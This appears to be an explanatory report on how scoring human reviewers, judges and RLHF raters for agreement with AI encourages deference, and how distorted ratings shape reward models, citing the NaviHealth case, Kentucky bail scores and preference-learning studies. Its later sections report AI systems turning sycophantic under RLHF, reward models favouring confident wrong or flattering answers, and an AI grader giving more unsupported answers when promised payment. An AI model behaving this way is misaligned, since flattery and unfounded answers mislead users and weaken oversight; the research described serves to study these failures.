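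By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and a similar class action was under way in Connecticut. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed to file arguments between October 2026 and March 2027 on whether the California case can cover other customers. The court had not yet decided whether Cigna's doctors had reviewed the claims as the law requires.

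## When does scoring make reviewers defer to the AI?

Reviewers defer to an AI when they let its judgment replace their own. Some accept its recommendation because they had no time to check it. Others check it, conclude that it is probably wrong and accept it anyway, because they could lose a bonus or a job for disagreeing. Deference is often sensible, so scoring does harm only through the deference it adds.

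Suppose a benefits officer working alone would decide 80 of 100 applications correctly, the AI would get 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree about 26 applications, and the AI would be right about 18 of those. An officer who knows nothing else about a disagreement should therefore accept the AI's recommendation. But suppose that in five of the other eight cases, the file contains a medical letter that the AI never received, and the letter proves the AI wrong.

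| Officer's practice | Overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own view | 26 | 80 |
| Always accepts the AI's recommendation | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides only when the letter proves the AI wrong | 5 | 95 |

If the employer starts paying a bonus for agreeing with the AI, an officer who used to override it in those five cases has a reason to stop. If the officer does, five more people get the wrong decision, while the agreement score rises from 95% to 100%.

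Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other information. It can occur even when people face no penalty. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of the events that the aid was set to miss, while those who had the aid noticed 59%. Psychologists call such misses errors of omission. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction from the machine even though better information contradicts it.

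An officer with automation bias doesn't open the medical letter, while an officer who fears for their score may read it and still confirm the refusal.

### Within 1% of the algorithm

The clearest reported case of staff being scored on how closely they matched an algorithm comes from NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated it in 2023 for the health news outlet STAT, in articles reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. NaviHealth managed patients' care after hospital stays for private plans under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with a database of six million others and estimated how many days they would need in a nursing home.

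Case managers, many of them trained therapists, ran the algorithm and collected the medical records. They then either asked for more care or recommended that payment stop, and a company doctor made the final decision. According to internal documents that STAT obtained, NaviHealth's target for 2022 was to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and for 2023 it narrowed this to less than 1%.

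The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm estimated 100 days in total for ten patients, their stays could add up to no more than 101. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man in his 80s with an estimate of 17 days. If all 27 had the same estimate, the total would be 459 days, and the 1% target would leave fewer than five extra days for the whole group, compared with almost 14 under the old target.

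Another patient, partly paralysed by a stroke, was given an estimate of 20 days, although the average for severely impaired stroke patients was almost double that. A case manager who secured an average stay for her would use about four times those five days, and could then stay on target only if other patients left early.

Former employees told STAT that missing the target could get them disciplined or fired, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this target, and for filing documents late. She and two other former case managers said the company refused most of their requests to extend a stay. *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), from the Association of Health Care Journalists, also highlights the finding that the company's doctors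 deferred to the algorithm when employees argued for more time.

UnitedHealth said NaviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to use it that way. It said medical directors made adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson added that the 1% target used company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that missing it led only to a closer look. But one of the documents listed the target among an individual case manager's goals for 2023, and a staff presentation tracked case managers against it each month. Even as one of several measures, the target gave case managers a reason not to ask for more days.

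The documents are good evidence that the 2022 and 2023 targets existed, but they don't show how many patients lost care because of them, and only three former employees described their effects. The targets also can't explain earlier cases of deference to the algorithm. In 2019, another insurer that used NaviHealth stopped paying for the care of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, on the 17th day of her stay. The algorithm had predicted 16.6 days, and a NaviHealth medical director cited that figure. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative".

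### What the lawsuit could reveal

Families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their complaint's claim that 90% of the denials were wrong has circulated widely since. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the figure covers only denials that patients appealed, and that about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have rechecked the other 9,980, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

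Federal law blocked several of the families' legal claims, but the judge let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide on insurance claims. The court hasn't yet ruled on whether the algorithm took over that role.

The most useful evidence may come from UnitedHealth's personnel records. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge told the company to hand over documents on performance evaluation, pay and discipline for the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about care after hospital stays. The documents must go back to November 2017, before the company began using nH Predict. The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more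 than doubled after it adopted NaviHealth and the algorithm. Researchers can't tell from that increase how much was due to scoring and how much to the algorithm. They might be able to if they could compare dated records of each change in staff targets with monthly denials.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other customers. The court expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026, the two sides were arguing over a late defence about the price of the insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). NaviHealth has been called Home & Community Care since 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Humana, which also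 used the algorithm, faces a similar suit.

Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches, so they had little chance to form their own views. NaviHealth's case managers often formed their own views after meeting patients and reading their records, but they were penalised under the target for acting on them.

### Must Chinese judges explain why they reject AI advice?

According to a widely repeated claim, Chinese judges must give written reasons when they reject an AI's recommendation. A commentary in China Daily repeats the claim and adds that some judges may accept advice they doubt because they are reluctant to challenge the system. The commentary draws on the Supreme People's Court's account of its "smart court" system. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2022) published that account in an engineering journal as *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems*,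 and Chen reported it in *China’s court AI reaches every corner of justice system*. Xu, who ran the court's information centre, said the system reached the desk of every working judge. It recommends laws, drafts documents and corrects what it identifies as human errors in verdicts.

None of the 20 articles in the court's formal rules on AI requires judges to explain why they rejected its advice. The court issued these rules in December 2022, a few months after that account, under the title *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields*. Under Article 5, AI may never decide a case in place of a judge, and its results serve only as a reference. Users may choose whether to use it and may stop at any time. A local court's software could still prompt judges for reasons, but a national duty to give them would fit badly with the right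 to stop using the system.

Later guidance has kept this position. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas* found no legislation specifically on AI in criminal proceedings and cites the 2022 opinion as the courts' guidance, alongside ordinary procedural and data protection law. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), the court's work report of March 2026 also left responsibility with judges alone. Two months later, Meng and Liu (2026) warned that AI agents could hollow out judges' core powers. The warning appears in *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, a guide to these tools written for a group that includes Shenzhen's intermediate court.

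Judges may still be penalized indirectly for disagreeing with the AI. Article 5 of the 2022 opinion lets managers use AI results as a reference when they supervise judges' work. Under Article 10, courts are to develop software that warns when a ruling deviates from the usual standard. A judge can therefore ignore the AI's advice without explaining why in writing and still have the ruling flagged to a superior. At Court T, where one minor error cancelled the credit for 200 trouble-free cases, a judge would have good reason to avoid being flagged. This is an inference from the rules, and only data on flagged rulings could show whether judges change their decisions.

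Following the AI gives a judge less formal protection than qingshi, because the appeal court has promised nothing.

### Kentucky judges and the risk score

American courts offer a better test of what happens when judges have to explain their decisions. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. If the score was low or moderate, the judge had to release the defendant without money bail or give a reason for doing otherwise.

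In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges went back to their old habits. This suggests that having to give a reason is not enough to produce deference, which should have raised releases sharply and kept them high. Giving a reason is a small burden if it takes a few words and nobody reviews it. The burden would be much greater if a supervisor counted the overrides or a reviewer deducted points for weak explanations.

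In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Letting judges override the algorithm allows them to correct its mistakes, but also to introduce their own.

The recommendation did affect some decisions, probably because judges worried about blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared Kentucky bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made judges considerably more likely to be lenient. Kentucky's judges are elected. If they release someone who then commits a violent crime, voters may hear about it, but few people will ever learn that a judge jailed someone who would have been harmless. Albright's explanation is that a judge who had followed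 official advice could share the blame if a release went badly.

The Kentucky judges thus deferred to the algorithm when doing so protected them, and often overrode it otherwise. NaviHealth's target pushed case managers only towards the algorithm's number.

### Blame for missing what the AI caught

Doctors can also face blame from outside their workplace, in malpractice suits. In experiments, researchers can ask members of the public to act as jurors in an imagined case and vary only the AI's advice.

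*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. The AI had advised either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. When the AI advised standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it advised unusual care, participants did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose. Deferring to the AI was safest for the doctor when it advised standard care.

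The problem is worse for radiologists, because the AI may leave a record of what they missed. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) described to participants a lawsuit against a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
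|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI had caught the problem, but not clearly less when the AI had missed it too. In the brain bleed case, participants blamed the radiologist less if they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

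A radiologist who knows about such attitudes has more to fear from dismissing a correct warning than from accepting a false one, because a false warning usually leads to another scan and seldom to a lawsuit. This makes the radiologist less willing to override the AI's warnings. But it should have little effect when the AI finds nothing, because the radiologist can still lose a lawsuit after agreeing with it. Fear of being sued should therefore make radiologists report more suspected disease, but not make them agree with the AI more in general.

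These participants read short descriptions and gave their opinions alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, argue with each other and follow a judge's instructions. The experiments also measured what the public would think of a doctor, not how doctors behave. The results make it plausible that doctors would agree with an AI to protect themselves. This would be more plausible in a hospital that recorded every disagreement between its radiologists and its AI, since those records could end up in court.

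*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a related problem, in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the automated system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which confusing displays or a sudden handover from the autopilot gave operators little chance to understand what was going wrong.

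The idea fits an overseer who has formal authority over the final decision but whose score discourages them from using it. UnitedHealth's reply put responsibility on its medical directors, and China's top court puts it on judges. If the employer also rewards agreement with the machine, the overseer takes the blame for errors the employer rewarded them for letting through. But blame alone doesn't predict deference, because unequal penalties can also lead to too many overrides.

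### Accountability that makes people check

Some forms of accountability reduce automation bias. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used the flight simulation again, with an aid that was usually reliable but sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. They told some students that they would have to explain and justify their performance afterwards. Depending on the group, this meant their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response time or their performance on a separate tracking task. Another group wasn't accountable for anything.

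Students held accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Those held accountable for response time or tracking didn't show the same benefit. The result supports holding reviewers accountable for the quality of their decisions, but not scoring them on throughput.

The students could also find the right answer by checking the gauges, which were more reliable than the aid. At NaviHealth, case managers couldn't improve their scores by looking more closely at a patient, because they were scored against the algorithm's prediction. This kind of agreement score rewards the opposite of what Skitka and colleagues asked their students to do.

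Professionals may respond less than students to being told they are accountable. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested commercial pilots and found that telling them they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt more responsible for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. Experienced people may bring their own standards to a job, so that being told they are accountable changes little.

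Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed several decades of such experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. People think hardest and most self-critically when they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. People also think more carefully when they are judged on how they reached a decision than when they are judged only on how it turned out.

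When people know what their audience thinks, they tend to adopt that view, which saves them the effort of forming their own. If they commit to a decision before learning that they must justify it, they look for arguments in its favour instead of reconsidering it. Some mistakes persist under any kind of accountability because the person lacks the knowledge to do better.

These conditions explain much of the difference between the cases. The students in the simulation didn't know what their questioner hoped to hear, so their safest course was to get the answer right. NaviHealth's case managers knew the preferred number to a tenth of a day. Judges at Court T learn of a review only after they have ruled, and those who respond always defend their decisions, as Lerner and Tetlock would expect. A reviewer of AI outputs can treat the recommendation on the screen as the audience's opinion. Whether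 the reviewer does so depends on whether the employer asks "was this decision sound?" or "why did you disagree with the system?"

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws to name automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people for public benefits, loans or jobs, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

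The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these rules. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't mention how employers score overseers. It mostly binds the company that builds the system, which doesn't control a benefits office's bonuses. Article 26 binds the organisation that uses the system, and requires it to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A lawyer could argue that officers who lose pay for each override lack real authority to override, but the text doesn't state this explicitly. An office could train its staff about automation bias, give them a working override button and still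 rank them every month by how often they agreed with the AI.

The Act may also cover some scoring systems. It lists monitoring and evaluating workers as a high-risk use of AI, so software that used AI to score the benefits officer would also need human oversight. That rule would not cover a supervisor who calculated the same agreement rate in a spreadsheet.

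## What do distorted ratings do to the AI built on them?

A score that leads a benefits officer to accept a wrong refusal costs one applicant money, but when a score leads raters to pick the wrong answer, the mistake can reach everyone who uses a chatbot trained on their choices. The damage depends largely on whether the raters' mistakes cancel out or all lean in the same direction.

### From votes to a reward gap

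To turn choices into rewards, developers usually use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes it as the backbone of reward modelling. Each answer has a reward, which is a single number. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

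P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. The formula also works backwards, so a developer who knows how raters voted can infer the gap:

reward of A − reward of B = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

Suppose 60 of every 100 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B. If they all report honestly, the inferred gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Now suppose an agreement score leads half of them, whose own views also split 60 to 40, to report the view they expect most others to hold, and they guess the majority correctly. The 50 honest raters cast 30 votes for A and 20 for B, and the other 50 all vote for A. The recorded split is 80 to 20, and the inferred gap rises to about 1.39.

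If the conforming raters wrongly expect most people to choose B, the data split 30 to 70 in favor of B. The gap becomes −0.85, and the reward model ranks B first even though it is the less popular answer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised version of the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In their version, one setting controls how hard training pushes the chatbot from its starting point towards high-reward answers. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give A or B, then by their formula, at a setting of 1, it ends up giving A 60% of the time with honest ratings and 80% with the distorted ones. At a setting of 2, the figures are 69% and 94%, so with distorted ratings the chatbot gives B, which 40% of people prefer, only 6% of the time.

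A developer can't detect strategic voting from the votes alone, because 80 honest votes for A look the same as 30 honest ones and 50 strategic ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related proof that choices between two answers can't reveal what different types of rater prefer, and that finding this out requires rankings of at least three answers.

### Random and shared errors

Random mistakes do less harm. If every rater clicks the wrong button 10% of the time, a 60–40 split in favor of A becomes 58–42, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The gap in log-odds shrinks from 0.41 to 0.32, but A stays ahead. Collecting more ratings averages out chance fluctuations and makes the order clearer, but the gap stays too small.

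In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large AI model instead of human raters to label up to 300,000 pairs. When independent noise changed about a third of the labels, training results still improved with more data in the same pattern, but averaging out the noise took more data.

Collecting more ratings does not remove a distortion that raters share, and neither does taking a majority vote. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) models the observed share as the true share plus f × d, where f is the fraction of ratings affected and d is how far the affected ratings shift. In the conformity example, f is 0.5 and d is 40 percentage points, which adds 20 points to the true share of 60%. Ten times as many ratings would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure, 80%.

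Hiring more raters from the same contractor may also add less information than it seems. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculated that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters if ratings within each group have a modest correlation of 0.1. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate AI outputs. The paper's main concern, that distressed raters may favour emotionally validating answers, is also a hypothesis.

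There is evidence that some rating errors are systematic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two sets of ratings for raters who judged equivalent items inconsistently. Removing those raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If their errors had been purely random, removing them should have had little effect on the averages. Some verdicts would flip by chance whenever a panel shrinks, but the inconsistency also leaned in a particular direction. The analysis doesn't show whether scoring the raters contributed to the inconsistency.

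The effect of rating errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the labels on 30% of pairs before training reward models. Swapping labels on the clearest pairs left most of the reward signal intact, while swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Raters are probably most open to pressure on close pairs, where they have the least reason to trust their first impression.

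Raters may not hold very firm views on such pairs. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared chatbot answers and then justified their choices. On some pairs, the page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. If people can defend a choice they never made, a small reward might change many of their ratings, though Wu didn't test this.

### Haste favours answers that look right

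The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure among the conditions that shape ratings and warns that raters may reward confident answers even when they are wrong.

Reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, tend to favour features that a hurried rater can see at a glance. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that they rely too heavily on length, structure and style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available, and still found biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

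These biases don't prove that raters were in a hurry, since people with plenty of time may also like long answers. Careless ratings could also produce a bias towards length when no rater prefers long answers. As Wu swapped more labels at random, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward grew from 0.16 to 0.39.

An experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives better evidence that checking improves the result. The same raters labelled three similar sets of answer pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their ratings raised a reward model's test score by 0.4 points. When they could also use search engines and other AI systems under a full checking procedure, the gain was 3.2 points. The experiment didn't vary the time raters had, but a rater with five minutes per task would struggle to make much use of a search engine.

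Agreeing with the user can also make an answer look right. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply. For each, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeable responses a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

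The researchers then had a chatbot write several responses and kept the one with the highest reward. When they chose from more responses, the chosen one agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where agreement had earned a higher reward, and less often on the others. The reward model's bias thus predicted how the chatbot's answers would change, but the researchers didn't trace that bias to the raters' working conditions. Training can also make wrong answers more convincing, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

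### Conformity hides minority objections

In the 60–40 example, conformity cuts the number of recorded objections to A from 40 to 20. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how losing disagreement affects the finished AI. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. They trained seven AI models on several versions of the toxicity ratings and measured how much less toxic the models' answers became.

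| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, so the last version left little to train on. This may explain much of its poor result. Comparing the average with the first rater's rating is fairer, because both versions have one rating per answer. The average did much better, so the other raters' opinions contained useful information. An AI model scored the toxicity, and its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time.

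If the raters had hidden their objections to protect an agreement score, even the version with every individual rating would have been closer to the majority vote.

### Deference makes the AI its own reference

Some developers have an AI suggest labels and ask people to check them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 people, who sorted quotes from community discussions into themes such as "mistrust" or "family and friends". Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

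When people worked alone, their majority labels included 40% of the labels that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had proposed. When other people saw GPT-4's suggestions first, this share rose to between 81% and 87%. The share of suggestions that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. People didn't work faster with the suggestions, but they felt more confident.

The researchers then graded the same GPT-4 labels against both sets of human labels. On a common accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. The themes found in the data also changed. "Basing decisions on data" applied to 4 of 200 quotes when people worked alone and 19 when they saw suggestions.

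The suggestions may have helped some people notice themes they had missed, and specialists might have resisted them more. The experiment also didn't test a reward for matching the AI, which would give people another reason to accept its labels. If a developer trains an AI's next version on labels influenced by the AI's suggestions, that version learns partly from its predecessor's output, recorded as human judgments.

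Paying raters for accuracy gives them less incentive to check the AI's work as the AI improves. Suppose a rater earns ten cents for each correct label and can fix every AI error by checking carefully. If the AI gets 80 labels out of 100 right, checking them all earns the rater an extra $2. If it gets 98 right, the same work earns only an extra 20 cents, so the employer would have to pay ten times as much per correct label to offer the same incentive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites earlier research showing that accuracy pay can become prohibitively expensive for this reason.

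### Better statistics, weaker oversight

Conformity can make a reward model look more accurate. Developers often test a reward model on ratings they left out of its training. In the 60–40 example, a model that always predicts A matches 60% of honest ratings but 80% of the distorted ones. Its measured accuracy rises because the raters have become more predictable.

Random errors can also be hard to see in this measure. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. When he swapped half of them, which leaves no information about quality, choosing the answer with the highest reward out of 64 was no better than choosing at random. The chosen answer's reward still rose with the number of answers, so a developer who watched only rewards would have seen steady progress.

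Approval rates have a similar weakness. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 AI outputs and never reject a sound one. The table shows what happens if a time limit cuts the share of faulty outputs they catch from 80% to 30%, and then the AI improves.

| | Faulty outputs | Faulty outputs caught | Approval rate | Faulty outputs released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 100 | 80 | 92% | 20 |
| Hurried reviewers | 100 | 30 | 97% | 70 |
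| Hurried reviewers, better AI | 60 | 18 | 98% | 42 |

The approval rate rises at each step, but even with the better AI, more than twice as many faulty outputs get through as when the reviewers had enough time.

OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when it released and then withdrew an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training rewards. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI itself said that most tests before the release had looked good and that the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had been uneasy about its tone. The case shows how approval can hide a fault that a few careful testers notice, but it doesn't show that scoring distorts ratings, because nobody was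 scoring those users on their clicks.

### Other sources of feedback

Developers don't rely only on human ratings, and Google has said that its raters' work doesn't directly affect its algorithms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, lists experts, AI feedback and automatic checks as other sources of preference labels. A program can test whether code runs or a proof is valid, so a rater's fear of a low score can't change the result. Developers can also write principles and have an AI grade answers against them. Shapira and colleagues saw their results as an argument for such alternatives, because a bias that comes from human preferences will persist even if the reward model learns those preferences perfectly.

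AI graders can respond to incentives too. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on texts that didn't contain enough information to determine a person's occupation, so the correct response was that it couldn't tell. Its rate of unsupported answers about well-known people, measured against invented ones, was 17.0%. Adding a promise of payment for giving an answer to the instructions raised the rate to 29.3%. Adding a threat to remove annotators with low accuracy raised it to 25.7%, even though such a threat would seem to encourage more care. A developer who copies a human rater's instructions into an AI grader's prompt could therefore also copy some of the distortion.

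No published study appears to have changed how raters were scored or paid and then measured the effect on an AI trained with their ratings. *Skywork-Reward-V2* changed the raters' tools, and Ali and colleagues changed their method of combining ratings. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues changed people's training, the information on screen or the wording of the question. They found that these changes could alter both people's choices and the rewards an algorithm learned from them, but their participants compared sequences of moves in a simple driving game, not chatbot answers.

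Such a study would be hard to do with ordinary company data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that a finished model's performance reflects many raters' work, is known only late and is a noisy measure of any one person's effort. A developer could instead assign raters at random to flat pay or an agreement bonus, give both groups the same pairs, and train one chatbot on each set of ratings. Experts with enough time to check the facts could then compare the two chatbots' answers without knowing which was which.

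## Which ways of scoring do less damage?

An employer that stopped scoring its overseers would not necessarily get honest judgments. Comparing two long answers takes effort, and a rater on flat pay earns the same for clicking at random. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out that someone who cares only about pay has no reason to spend effort on a report that earns nothing extra. Most people on flat pay were honest in the sweets game, but honesty there took almost no effort.

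Carelessness is also common enough to matter. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites research that found noise in more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets, though some of that may be honest disagreement. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that up to 40% of online workers used AI to cheat on a summarising task. A manager needs a way to detect such work without also punishing slow reading or honest disagreement.

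### Comparing raters with experts or with themselves

*How Humans Help LLMs* shows why counting how often a rater's labels match an expert's works badly for close pairs. In the paper's model, a rater judges some pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The manager wants to know how large the careful share is, but two careful people often disagree on close pairs, so a mismatch with the expert doesn't show that the rater was careless.

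Suppose that in every pair, 70% of careful people would prefer one answer and 30% the other. A rater who is always careful matches a careful expert 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A rater who flips a coin on one pair in five matches the expert 56.4% of the time. The expert would have to label about 10,000 pairs to tell these two raters apart with a 5% risk of error in either direction.

Real datasets contain clearer pairs, but for three of the four datasets in the paper, experts would still need to check roughly 100 to 500 pairs per rater, even with the best possible use of the data. If each rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly assessment could require several hundred expert checks per rater. A company that can afford this could hire the experts to do the rating instead, but it would still need a way to assess them.

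The paper's alternative is self-consistency monitoring, in which the platform shows a rater some pairs twice and checks whether the answers match. If a careful rater repeats the same choice 95% of the time, the rater who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs will repeat it 86% of the time. About 110 repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart with the same risk of error. Raters have no reason to hide an unusual opinion. If Dana prefers the short ibuprofen answer both times, the answers match regardless of what anyone else chose.

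The method's weakness is that it assumes careless answers are random. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and one who copies a chatbot may be almost as consistent. Others could keep notes to stay consistent, and someone who rightly changes their mind loses points. The paper supports the method with theory and calculations on existing preference data, not with a trial on working raters.

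The way the employer bases pay on checks also matters. Some platforms use a pass mark, removing anyone below a minimum accuracy. Raters can then reduce their effort until they are only just safe, and the more items the employer checks, the closer to the mark they can aim. Pay that rises gradually, with every consistent answer, keeps rewarding extra care. In the paper's model, increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the employer's loss from not seeing effort directly to about a quarter under gradual pay, but only to about 44% under a pass mark.

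### Gold questions that look ordinary

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, used a similar model to work out what makes a good gold question. The question should have a nearly certain answer, because if careful people split evenly on a pair, a rater's choice doesn't show whether they read it. It should also look like the ordinary items, because raters who can recognise the test can save their effort for it.

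To find such questions, they used a reward model to pick the pairs on which it was most confident. In the most confident tenth of pairs, the answer it scored higher matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they examined. They suggest that experts then filter the list, which is important because reward models tend to give high scores to long, confident and agreeable answers. Without that filtering, a rater could fail the test for spotting an error in a polished answer.

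They tried this with 90 people on Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs of chatbot answers. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys.

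| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other pairs, if both gold answers were right | Accuracy on other pairs, if at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless raters somewhat better, with a gap of 11 percentage points compared with 7. This shows that gold questions can identify careful people, but the experiment couldn't test whether they make people careful, because every participant had gold questions and a bonus. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about difficult ones.

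Two questions are also too few for decisions about pay, since a rater who flips a coin passes both a quarter of the time. With 20 gold questions and a pass mark of 16, that rater would pass about 0.6% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. They warn that raters can learn to recognise the questions in a small stock and exploit this.

When gold questions have near-certain answers, raters also have little to gain by guessing the official view on a pair they find debatable, because they can infer that it probably isn't a gold question.

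### Blind checks on a random sample

Expert checks can motivate careful work even when they are too few to measure each person precisely. In a blind re-review, the employer draws a random sample of finished decisions, and a trusted person judges each item again without knowing the first decision or who made it. The employer pays a bonus when the two decisions match, and a flat sum for everything it didn't check.

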